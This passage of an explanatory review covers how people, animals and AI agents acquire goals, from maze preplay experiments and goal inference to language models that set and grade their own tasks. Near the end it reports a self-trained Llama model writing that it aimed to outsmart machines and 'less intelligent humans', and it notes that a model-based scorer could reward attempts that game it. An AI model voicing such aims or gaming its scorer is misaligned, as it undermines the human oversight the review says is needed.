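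Reuse alone does not show that people had simulated anything, because they might have walked to a familiar spot near the object and planned the rest when they got there. The researchers therefore compared first moves from two starting points, one on a practised path and one in a new part of the maze. The last column gives their results as percentages, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

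| New object | Route from practised path | Route from new area | First move slower from new area by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance, start partway along the path | 56 steps | 44 steps | 6% |
| Near the path, known in advance | Same length | Same length | 12% |
| Near the path, not known in advance | Same length | Same length | 19% |
| Far from the path, known in advance | Same length | Same length | 19% |

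In the last three comparisons, participants started where the route to the new object left the practised path, so they could not just repeat what they had practised. They were still faster there than in the new area. The third comparison is the most interesting because participants did not know which object they would have to collect, so they had no instruction to prepare for it.

However, people may also respond faster in familiar places because they need less time to get their bearings. A better control would be a starting point that participants had passed just as often but from which they had no reason to simulate a trip to the object. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that each experiment's results may have another explanation, such as a reluctance to risk unknown paths, but argue that Multitask Preplay explains all of them together. They also call their evidence indirect, because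 it consists of response times and route choices, and suggest using eye tracking or brain imaging.

Participants behaved similarly in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where they collected gems in a large world with lava and water in the way. They saw the full map during practice but only their immediate surroundings in the test. They reused old paths 67.1% of the time when they knew which gem they would have to find, and 67.3% when they did not. As a check, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that can interpret images, to compare the paths, and found about 64% reuse in both conditions.

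### People fall between planning and preplay

Carvalho and colleagues gave the same tasks to several kinds of simulated agent. In the shortcut test, the results were as follows.

| | Solved the new task | Reused the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning alone | 0% | – |
| Hindsight relabelling | 5.56% | – |
| Predicting which landmarks lie ahead | 7.65% | – |
| Planning at the time, breadth-first | Could find a route | 0% |
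| Planning at the time, depth-first | Could find a route | 39.0% |
| Multitask Preplay | 97.74% | 99.5% |
| People | Usually succeeded | 62.8% |

Breadth-first search examines all short routes before longer ones, so it finds the shortcut. Depth-first search follows one route as far as it can before trying another, so it often returns a longer one. Relabelling predictably did poorly because the new object was never on a path the agent had taken. The test shows that relabelling cannot explain what people did here, but it does not show that relabelling is a poor method in general.

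People reused old paths less often than Multitask Preplay, by 37 percentage points, and more often than depth-first search, by 24 points. If people relied on preplay in about 39% of attempts and on depth-first search in the rest, they would reuse old paths 62.8% of the time. The response times are better evidence for preplay, because an agent that plans every route from scratch would not be expected to start faster on a longer, familiar path. The results fit a mixture of stored solutions and fresh planning better than either one alone.

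### Ten thousand new worlds

The researchers also tested whether preplay helps an artificial agent in places it has never seen. They used the standard version of Craftax, the game the gem experiment was based on. The agent has to gather materials, make tools and use them to reach further goals, and a single reward function adds up everything it achieves. They trained agents in up to 512 worlds and tested them in 10,000 new ones.

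Dyna and Multitask Preplay each had a million real steps of training and the same amount of simulation. Dyna simulated attempts to earn the overall reward. Multitask Preplay simulated attempts at subtasks that were possible at that moment, such as mining a diamond it could see when it already had a pickaxe, and used the results to improve its estimates for the overall task as well. Multitask Preplay did best in the new worlds, and its lead grew with the number of training worlds. Giving Dyna random subtasks to simulate did not produce the same benefit.

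Multitask Preplay's advantage depended partly on regularities that the worlds shared, such as which objects usually appeared together. Its performance fell when the researchers broke this pattern by placing objects at random. Similarly, a shopper benefits from knowing that a street with a café often has a grocery store too.

Both agents used the game itself as a perfect world model. Carvalho and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a real agent has to learn its model and will make mistakes. Small mistakes accumulate over a simulated path, so a model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time gets a whole 15-step simulation right only about 74% of the time.

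Other agents already train inside models they have learned. Carvalho and colleagues compared Multitask Preplay with one such agent, which Dedieu and colleagues published in 2025. It learns to predict what will happen in Craftax with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and practises on the experience that the transformer generates. Dyna uses the same basic idea, with a table instead of a neural network. Dedieu and colleagues' agent completed more tasks on average within a single game than Multitask Preplay. Multitask Preplay succeeded at a wider range of tasks across games, although its perfect model gave it an advantage. Carvalho and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

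When an agent learns its model, it may also have to learn to predict the reward. It can then find situations in which the model wrongly predicts a high reward and practise reaching them, and only real experience will expose the mistake.

### World models inside capable agents

Some agents learn only by trial and error, without a separate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-stage goals, its policy must still contain a world model.

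The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a sticky door opens an unknown proportion of the time. Someone could tell the agent to try the door 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most 60 openings or more than 60. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, and its first action can reveal its choice. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability that the door opens. Doing this for every action in every state recovers a complete model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

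The accuracy of the recovered model depends on how capable the agent is:

error ≤ √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1) × (1 − *f*)))

- *p* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state.
- *n* is the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle.
- *f* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. At 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often.

For a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 stages, 0.075 for 101 stages and 0.024 for 1,001. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door opens once in 1,000 attempts, the 101-stage agent's estimate could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability.

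The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the complete state and get from any state to any other, and that it meets the required standard on every goal the proof uses. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker version of the last assumption in a random environment with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

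The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it always makes the best choice. The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals with a single stage, such as reaching one object in a maze.

Multitask Preplay uses a world model to build a policy for many goals, while the proof recovers a world model from such a policy. The proof shows that the policy contains the information needed for a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to simulate anything. An agent could therefore pass every test in the theorem without ever imagining a goal it had not pursued.

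### Sequences in the brains of resting rats

Carvalho and colleagues took the name preplay from neuroscience. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, and they often fire again in the same order when it later rests or sleeps. Neuroscientists call this replay and have proposed that it strengthens memories, helps the animal plan, or both.

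In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported preplay, in which cells fire in a sequence before an animal has been on a track, then fire in the same order once it is there. This may not be like imagining a trip, because the brain may have a stock of ready-made sequences and assign one to a new place when the animal arrives. If so, the earlier firing did not represent the track. Other neuroscientists dispute that preplay happens. In 2015 Silva, Feng and Foster reported finding sequences that represented a track only after rats had been on it.

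A 2015 experiment by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues is closer to the grocery store example. Rats watched food arrive in a part of a maze that they could see but not enter. While the rats rested, their brain cells fired in sequences that matched the routes the rats later ran there. The researchers did not find this for a similar part of the maze without food. The food may therefore have made the rats' brains prepare for a place they had not visited, much as the algorithm picks a nearby goal to simulate. But the experiment did not show that the sequences helped the rats find the food. Carvalho and colleagues say the function of preplay is still unclear, and offer their algorithm as one possible explanation for neuroscientists to test.

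### Liking someone after an imagined meeting

The maze experiments tested whether people learn routes from simulation, and other experiments have tested whether simulation also changes what people like. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked participants to name places and people they knew. They paired places that felt neutral to the participants with people the participants liked or disliked, and asked them to imagine meeting each person at the paired place.

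Afterwards, participants liked the places more, especially those where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. The first experiment had only 18 participants, and they knew the people they liked better than the ones they disliked, so familiarity might explain the difference. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered second experiment with 30 participants, in which they matched the people for familiarity. In the first experiment, liking also increased for places paired with disliked people. Thinking about a place repeatedly may therefore have made it more appealing, whatever happened in the imagined scene.

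Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, tested whether such changes follow the same learning rule as real rewards. On each of 96 trials, 49 participants chose between two acquaintances they felt neutral about, then spent eight seconds imagining a scene with the one they chose. For some acquaintances, 80% of the scenes were pleasant, such as receiving birthday wishes. For others, only 30% were, and the rest were neutral or unpleasant, such as getting a bicycle back broken. Participants then rated how pleasant the scene had been.

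Dabas and colleagues counted each rating as 1 or 0 and used it as the reward in a learning rule like the corridor agent's, but with no next state. This rule explained the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than any alternative, including a simple habit of repeating earlier choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that also responds to prediction errors about real rewards, tracked the rule's prediction errors.

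Participants came to prefer the acquaintances they had imagined in more pleasant scenes, and liked them more after the experiment than before. They did not like the other acquaintances any less, despite imagining many disappointing meetings with them. Dabas and colleagues suggest that the disappointing scenes were less vivid or not unpleasant enough, or that repeatedly imagining someone makes them more likeable, which hid any decline.

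There is some evidence that imagination mattered. The researchers estimated from brain activity how vividly participants imagined each scene, and for the acquaintances with mostly pleasant scenes, more vivid scenes also received stronger ratings. But the researchers did not compare the participants with people who only read the sentences, so participants may simply have learned which names came with pleasant sentences, without needing to imagine anything.

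### Where imagined goals come from

Simulation gives an agent experience, but something still has to propose a goal to simulate and judge whether the simulated attempt succeeded.

| | Source of experience | What proposes the goal | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Real and simulated steps | The designer | The reward stored in the world model |
| Hindsight relabelling | Real attempts | The outcome of the attempt | A test supplied by the designer |
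| Multitask Preplay | Simulated detours from a real path | A random choice among available goals | A reward rule for each goal, supplied by the designer |
| Imagined meetings with acquaintances | Scenes written by the experimenters | The experimenters' instructions | The participant's own feeling |

Relabelling comes closest to finding new goals, because the agent learns about outcomes it wasn't trying to reach. But the agent reaches these outcomes only by accident, and relabelling doesn't distinguish the useful ones from the rest.

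Multitask Preplay picks at random from goals it already knows about, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. In the maze experiments, the agent replayed stretches of 40 steps and simulated two detours of up to 15 steps from each point, or up to 1,200 simulated steps per stretch. Trying 100 goals from each point would take up to 60,000. Carvalho and colleagues suggest choosing goals by how uncertain the agent is about them, how likely it is to need them, or how quickly it is learning, but they have not tested these rules.

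An ordinary reward model can describe all the maze results. In this model, each object gives a fixed reward of 1 when the agent collects it, and the agent learns about several rewards at once. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how people learn to reach a goal before they need it, but not about whether the goal is something other than a reward.

The imagined meetings are different because the reward was the participant's own response to an event that never happened, so no real outcome could show that the response was mistaken. Dabas and colleagues warn that this may help sustain anxiety and depression, because a person who keeps imagining that a meeting will go badly can learn to dislike it without finding out how it would have gone.

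## Passing a goal from one person or machine to another

Agents can also take goals from other agents. They cannot read one another's minds, so they have to rely on what others do and say. Suppose a girl sees her father switch on a lamp with his elbow because he is carrying two cups. A goal could pass between them in four ways:

- She copies his action and presses the switch with her elbow.
- She infers that he wanted light, and presses the switch with her hand.
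- He tells her that he wants the lamp on.
- They form a joint goal, such as lighting the whole house for a party, and each does part of the work.

A girl who copies the elbow movement may light the lamp without knowing that the goal was to light it. Copying a movement is not simple either. *Popperian Dogs* gives the example of a quail that watches another quail peck a lever. The watching quail sees something very different when it pecks the lever itself, so it is unclear how it matches the two actions.

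### Infants who switch on a light

*What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. The infants used their foreheads too if her hands had been resting on the table, but they used their hands if she had wrapped herself in a cloth as though she were cold. One explanation is that the infants considered why she had used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had a reason, but if they were under the cloth, she may just have wanted the light on. Psychologists call this rational imitation.

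*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports the same pattern. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch, compared with 4 of 14 when her hands were occupied. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so the groups differed only in how often they added the head touch. The researchers then tested whether the odd sight of the adult had distracted infants from her head movement. When infants were already familiar with the sight, 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although her hands were still occupied. If the infants had been reasoning about her hands, they should have copied it as rarely as before.

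Another study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found that 16-month-olds copied the head touch equally often whether the adult's hands were covered (10 of 20 infants) or visible (5 of 10). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants copy the movement when their posture resembles the adult's and the movement has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that those results also have other explanations. The head-touch experiment is therefore no longer strong evidence that infants reason about an adult's goal.

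*Infant action understanding* reports that infants who had practised using a cane as a tool later copied the goal of an adult's tool use. Among infants who had not practised beforehand, success depended on how skilled they already were. Both groups paid similar attention to the scene, so distraction does not explain the difference. Infants may understand another person's plan better when they can make a similar plan themselves.

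### Planning run backwards

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can reverse this by asking, for each possible goal, how likely someone with that goal would be to act as they did. Bayes' rule then updates the observer's beliefs:

new probability of a goal = (old probability × chance of the action given that goal) ÷ (sum of the same product for every goal)

Suppose a woman walks up a street to a T-junction, with a café on the left and a library on the right. An observer thinks the two destinations are equally likely and assumes she takes the best step 90% of the time.

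| | Before she moves | She walks up the street | She turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this step if she wants the café | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of this step if she wants the library | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that she wants the library | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first step doesn't help the observer work out where she is going, because she would take it on the way to either place. The second step is nine times as likely if she wants the library as if she wants the other place.

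Language models sometimes recognise when a step is ambiguous. In one example in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given a single move in a block-stacking task and rated every candidate goal equally likely. In another, it rated goals involving the block that had just moved as more likely, although that block was not prominent in the true goal.

### Allowing for mistakes

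Now suppose the library is locked, and the key hangs outside the café. The woman should turn left at the junction whichever place she wants to reach, but she turns right. The observer's conclusion depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

| What the observer assumes | Chance of turning right if she wants the café | Chance if she wants the library | Probability that she wants the library |
|---|---|---|---|
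| She never makes a mistake | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| She plans perfectly but takes a wrong step 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| She also overlooks the key 40% of the time | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

She turns right with probability 0.42 overall. In 40% of cases she forgets the key and turns right 90% of the time, and in the other 60% she remembers it and turns right only by accident. An observer who allows for her limited planning can learn her goal even when she plans badly.

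*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer that infers a person's goal from their behaviour. It models people as searching only a limited number of possibilities, carrying out a partial plan, and planning again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's behaviour has gone beyond it, and drops guesses that predict the behaviour badly. This also limits the observer's own computation, because it never has to find the best route to every possible goal.

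One test used mazes with three gems behind locked doors and keys that worked only once. In some paths, the player had to go back for a forgotten key, or wasted a key and got stuck. Eight people watched ten such paths and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the model's, compared with 0.51 for a rival model that assumed good planning and random slips. The rival model treated going back as a likely slip, so its estimates of the player's goal changed too little in response.

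The rival model also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had prepared it using the same paths they tested it on. On a larger set of paths, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model picked the right gem 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for the rival. After three-quarters of the path, the rival was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%. Without the preparation, the rival did no better than guessing in these mazes, even after considering 250,000 states, compared with about 2,100 for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model.

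Eight people are too few to show that human observers generally reason this way. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a larger test in which 60 people inferred goals and actions. In the goal trials, they saw someone act on an arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements that person intended. A planning model's answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.88, significantly higher than any alternative.

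### Working out an invented goal from six shots

In these experiments, the observer chose between simple goals that the researchers had written. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used goals that players had invented. In its game, which is similar to Angry Birds, a player launches a ball past bins, conveyor belts, portals and other objects. The player chooses only the power, from 1% to 100%, and the angle, in whole degrees, so a computer can simulate all 36,000 possible shots.

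Participants explored each of five levels for at least 30 seconds and then invented a goal. They described it in words, assigned points to different outcomes, and recorded at least six attempts. One participant awarded 5 points for lifting the ball over the conveyor belts without touching a portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin, and −5 for hitting the portal. The researchers removed 20 people who had made no real attempt to follow the instructions, which left 394 goals. A language model translated these into scoring programs like those for the bedroom games, and the researchers checked and corrected the translations.

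The researchers then tested whether a computer could identify which goal a player was pursuing. They used the 354 goals with enough usable attempts. They gave the computer a player's shots and two to eight candidate goals for the same level, including the right one.

1. For each candidate, it simulates all 36,000 shots and scores them with the goal's program.
2. It spreads each score over neighbouring shots, so that a near miss earns some credit.
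3. It converts the scores into probabilities, with higher-scoring shots more likely.
4. It multiplies together the probabilities of the player's shots and picks the goal with the largest product.

Suppose the first two shots are each three times as likely under goal A as under goal B, and a third, badly aimed shot is twice as likely under B. Together, the shots are 3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5 times as likely under A, so the computer still picks A.

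The method did better than guessing with every number of candidates from two to eight. With four candidates, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, it beat chance in all ten versions of the levels. Guessing was the only comparison, so the experiment does not show whether programs work better than a simpler description of the goals. Davidson and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it is far from perfect.

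The published fit suggests why. On 53 goals not used for tuning, the method gave a typical shot about 2.4 times the probability it would have if players shot at random, assuming natural logarithms. Over six shots, the factor is about 200. But identifying a player's goal mainly requires telling it apart from other goals for the same level. Many of those also involve getting the ball into a bin, so the same shots can score well under several of them.

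Players also missed, and they scored lower on average when a small change in aim would lose many points (a correlation of −0.52). Their shots were therefore a poorer guide to the goals that required precision. The method gives some credit for near misses but treats every shot as an attempt at a high score, so it would give wrong results if a player deliberately showed what a bad shot looks like.

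The study had no human observers, so it does not show that people infer goals this way. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites earlier work by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, in which a model with program-like goals captured much of how people infer one another's goals. Those goals were much simpler, such as reaching one or more places. An observer may also be able to predict what someone will do without inferring a goal. The system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) predicts the actions of people and machines by writing programs that reproduce their behaviour, without inferring their goals.

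### Descriptions that become goals

Telling someone a goal can save them this work if they understand the words. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an early agent that learned goals from descriptions. It moved around a simple simulated world, picking up objects and bringing food or water to animals and plants to make them grow. After each attempt, a simulated partner described what the agent had achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The partner never gave it instructions or rewards.

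The agent stored each description as a possible goal and trained a neural network to judge whether a situation matched a description. In training, the descriptions the partner gave for a situation counted as matches, and other known descriptions counted as mismatches. The agent could then practise a goal and judge its own success. This method depends on the partner being thorough, because the agent treats an outcome the partner forgot to mention as one that did not happen.

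IMAGINE also made new goals by swapping words. If its goals included "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It could then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner had never mentioned. The same rule also produced impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that the agent learned only simple sentence patterns and was far from mastering language.

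*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader case for learning goals from language. Agents that invent goals from their own experience mostly aim for concrete outcomes similar to ones they have already seen. People also pursue abstract goals, and Colas and colleagues argue that language and culture help them do so. Words group different situations together, and grammar lets people combine old ideas into new ones. Stories and customs pass on what earlier generations found worth doing. Colas and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children turn adults' suggestions into inner speech, which they later use to guide themselves.

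This is a plausible account of where people get ideas for goals, but it does not establish what proportion of human goals comes from culture, which would be difficult to measure. Gareth Wild himself came up with the idea of parking in every space of a supermarket car park, but he needed the car park and, presumably, some familiarity with the idea of completing a set. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that animals and infants show complex thinking without language.

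### Advice from an earlier player

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested how much advice helps people and a computer model. Players had to discover both the rules and how to win in ten simple video games made of coloured squares. A third of the 120 human participants learned only by playing. The others also received written advice from an earlier player, either a person or the model.

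The model considers possible programs for the game, including different ways to win, and judges each by this rule:

belief in a program ∝ prior plausibility × fit with experience × fit with the advice

A language model estimates the last term, which is how likely someone who believed in that program would be to write that advice. For example, suppose a player thinks the aim is equally likely to be survival or destroying every green square, and is then advised to stay alive. Someone who believed the aim was survival would be 20 times as likely to write this as someone who believed it was destroying the squares, so the probability that the aim is survival rises to 20/21, about 95%. If the player then survives for a long time without winning, and this is a tenth as likely if the aim is survival as if it is destroying the squares, the probability falls to 2/3.

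Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the model's from 2.5 to 1.25. About 64% of messages included information about how to win, which was especially helpful when detailed. But 88% described how the game worked, so the improvement does not come from passing on goals alone. Advice helped little in games that depended on quick reactions.

About 11% of messages contained an error, and bad advice could stop players from learning. In one game, a person and a model that had received a false warning about green squares never touched them in the first three episodes. Other players touched them about five times in that period, so they could learn that the squares were harmless.

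### Keeping a plan between two people

Two people who want the same outcome still have to decide who does what, and each person's best action depends on the other's. Yu and Thompson (2026) studied this with a parking game in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*. Two players each chose one of up to six coloured spaces without seeing the other's choice. If they chose the same space, each paid 30 units. If they chose different spaces of the same colour, each got 10 units off the price of their space. With red spaces at 14 and 16 units, for example, they would pay 4 and 6.

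The researchers took three good plans from an earlier group of players. In one plan, the pair found the cheapest colour with at least two spaces. One player took the cheapest space and the other took the second cheapest, and they swapped roles each round. In the main experiment, 1,348 new participants each learned one plan well enough to predict the choices of the pair that had invented it. They then played in pairs, and some pairs could discuss their plan halfway through. The table gives the share of pairs that successfully followed a plan they had learned.

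| | Could talk halfway through | Could not talk |
|---|---|---|
| Both had learned the same plan | 59% | 24% |
| They had learned different plans | 52% | 11% |

Even two people who knew the same plan usually failed to follow it if they couldn't talk. One likely reason is that the plan had two roles, and neither player knew which one the other would take. Talking largely made up for having learned different plans, although pairs with different plans still made more mistakes than pairs with the same plan.

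Some pairs that couldn't talk settled on a simpler plan, which was easier to coordinate but less fair. They often dropped the turn-taking, so one player always got the better price. Talking also takes time and attention. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that infers a person's goal from what they do and say, and asks a question only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

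Yu and Thompson's experiment shows how people keep a joint plan, but it did not test whether they feel committed to a joint goal. Testing that would require giving one partner a good reason to leave and observing whether they stayed, or at least explained themselves before going. The participants were also paid adults, so the results provide little evidence about how children come to share goals.

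### Social approval as the reward

A simpler explanation, based on an ordinary reward model, is that people take up other people's goals because they like approval. A child copies an adult, the adult smiles, and the child learns to do it again. But copying does seem to have social meaning even for infants. *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* (Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas, 2024) found that infants and toddlers expected someone who had imitated a partner to respond when that partner was upset, but not when a new partner was. Infants might therefore copy people to build relationships with them, although the study measured what they expected of others, not why they copy.

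Approval may explain why someone adopts a goal, but it does not explain how they work out what the goal is. People who watched a player move through Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes inferred which gem the player wanted, even from failed attempts, although the player could not approve of their answers. They did not adopt the player's goal, so people can infer a goal without adopting it.

The advice experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations, though Colas and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. The advice helped even though the adviser was absent and could not react to what the player did. Years of approval may have taught people to follow advice, as a defender of the approval model could argue, but a player with that habit still has to interpret the message to know which squares to collect.

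If distraction explains the difference between conditions in the head-touch experiment, the result does not favour either account. Otherwise, it seems to count against approval too, because infants who copied only to please the adult should have copied her head movement whether or not her hands were free. IMAGINE shows that a machine can acquire goals without approval, but its programmers built in the tendency to adopt whatever the partner described.

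Approval is also a slow way to communicate a goal, while one clear sentence can be enough. A yes-or-no reaction can at best halve the number of possible goals, so identifying one of eight takes at least three reactions. It usually takes more, because the learner has to find informative things to try.

Goal inference is compatible with rewards in a broader sense. Davidson and colleagues' method recovers a program that scores each shot, and a learner could use that program as its own reward. The disagreement is about whether other people supply the reward through their reactions or the learner works out the rule from what those people do and say. Failed actions are a useful test because the learner never sees the intended outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18-month-olds offered to help adults whose plans had failed. Copying alone would have repeated the failure, so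 the infants must have had some idea of what the adults wanted. But the adults could see them helping, so the infants may have helped partly for approval.

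## Language models that set and grade their own tasks

Language models can create goals as well as pass them on. To train a model to reason, people usually collect problems with known answers and reward the model for each correct answer. Collecting these problems takes a lot of expert work, so researchers have built systems in which a language model supplies the task, the score or both.

### A task setter, an agent and a scorer

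The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built an agent that plays three-dimensional video games. It is a version of Google's language model Gemini that watches the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. After its initial training, it can improve in an unfamiliar game by repeating a loop:

1. One Gemini model watches the game and gives the agent a task that it can probably achieve from its current position, such as gathering berries.
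2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, according to whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, and the agent trains on it.
5. The task setter sees which skills are weak and sets more tasks that practise them.

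In this version of the autotelic loop, language models replace the designer's list of goals and test of success. The scorer is useful because commercial games rarely give outside programs access to their internal state, so a program cannot look up whether the agent has put out a campfire.

The team tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. They first used a fixed list of tasks to test whether the scores alone could drive improvement. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played the game for hours. However, the same Gemini model scored both the training attempts and these results, so some of the gain could come from attempts that get higher scores from Gemini without being better.

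A second test is less open to this objection. The team trained the agent with the full loop, in which Gemini set the tasks, and then told it step by step how to advance through the game. The agent got much further than it had before the training and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu after Gemini concentrated on that skill. But people chose the steps in the test and had told Gemini to focus on skills that help a player advance, so the test measured the agent's skills rather than its ability to find worthwhile goals.

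The team also trained the agent inside Genie 3, a learned world model that generates realistic scenes. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, which were set in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

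People contributed a lot before the loop began. Most of the agent's training data was recordings of human players, including some in which one person gave instructions while another played. Contractors also suggested tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, and the team adjusted the scorer's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The gameplay data was essential, since two ordinary Gemini models not trained on it succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games.

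### Problems that a computer can check

If a computer can work out the answer to a task, it can replace the model that judges the attempt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write problems and solve them, and used the programming language Python to check the answers. Each problem starts with a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns 5 into 11. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing:

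- **The output.** Python compares the solver's answer with 11.
- **The input.** Python runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts anything that produces 11.
- **The program.** The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and Python tests its program on further pairs.

To write a new problem of either of the first two types, the model looks at some of its earlier problems and tries to produce something different. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs. The model then attempts the problem several times. It earns 1 for a correct solution, and a separate reward for having written the problem:

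reward for writing = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed

If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves four times gets a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once gets 0.875. Problems it always or never solves get zero. Zhao, Wu and colleagues say they want problems of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems the model can still occasionally solve.

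The formula also measures present success rather than learning progress. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of four numbers will come out. The solver is right a quarter of the time, so with eight attempts the average reward for the problem is about 0.65. That is higher than the reward for a problem the model is halfway to mastering, even though the model can learn little from the scrambled one. The cartoon monsters with random tastes posed a similar problem for people.

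The researchers supplied only one example problem, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code then improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined score for coding and mathematics. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. Three models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text and code.

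Training the model to write better problems contributed relatively little. In a separate comparison, the full method raised a general-purpose model's score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve problems, and not to write better ones, still raised the score to 45.4, about 80% of the gain. The score reached only 43.8 when the model could not see its earlier problems while writing new ones. In this comparison, variety among the problems seems to have mattered more than training the model to judge difficulty.

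Rewarding a model for correct answers does not check the reasoning that led to them. A version of Meta's Llama trained on tasks it set itself wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. This passage alone does not show that the model pursued any such aim, but the reward would not have discouraged it from doing so.

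### Confidence as a reward

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems written by people, without the answers, and rewarded the models for being confident in what they wrote.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The researchers measure how far these probabilities are from being equal:

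certainty at one step = −average of ln(number of options × probability of each option)

Suppose there are only four options. If each has a probability of 25%, the certainty is 0. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 0.43. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 2.08. The reward for a solution is the average certainty over all its steps, regardless of whether the solution is right.

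The model wrote seven solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Training made the solutions with above-average certainty more likely and the others less likely. This raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters on a standard mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with correct answers. Neither kind of training included coding, but on a coding test, training on certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

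A model can be rewarded for agreeing with the most common of its own answers, rather than for confidence or correct answers. This version also scored 63.6% on the mathematics test.

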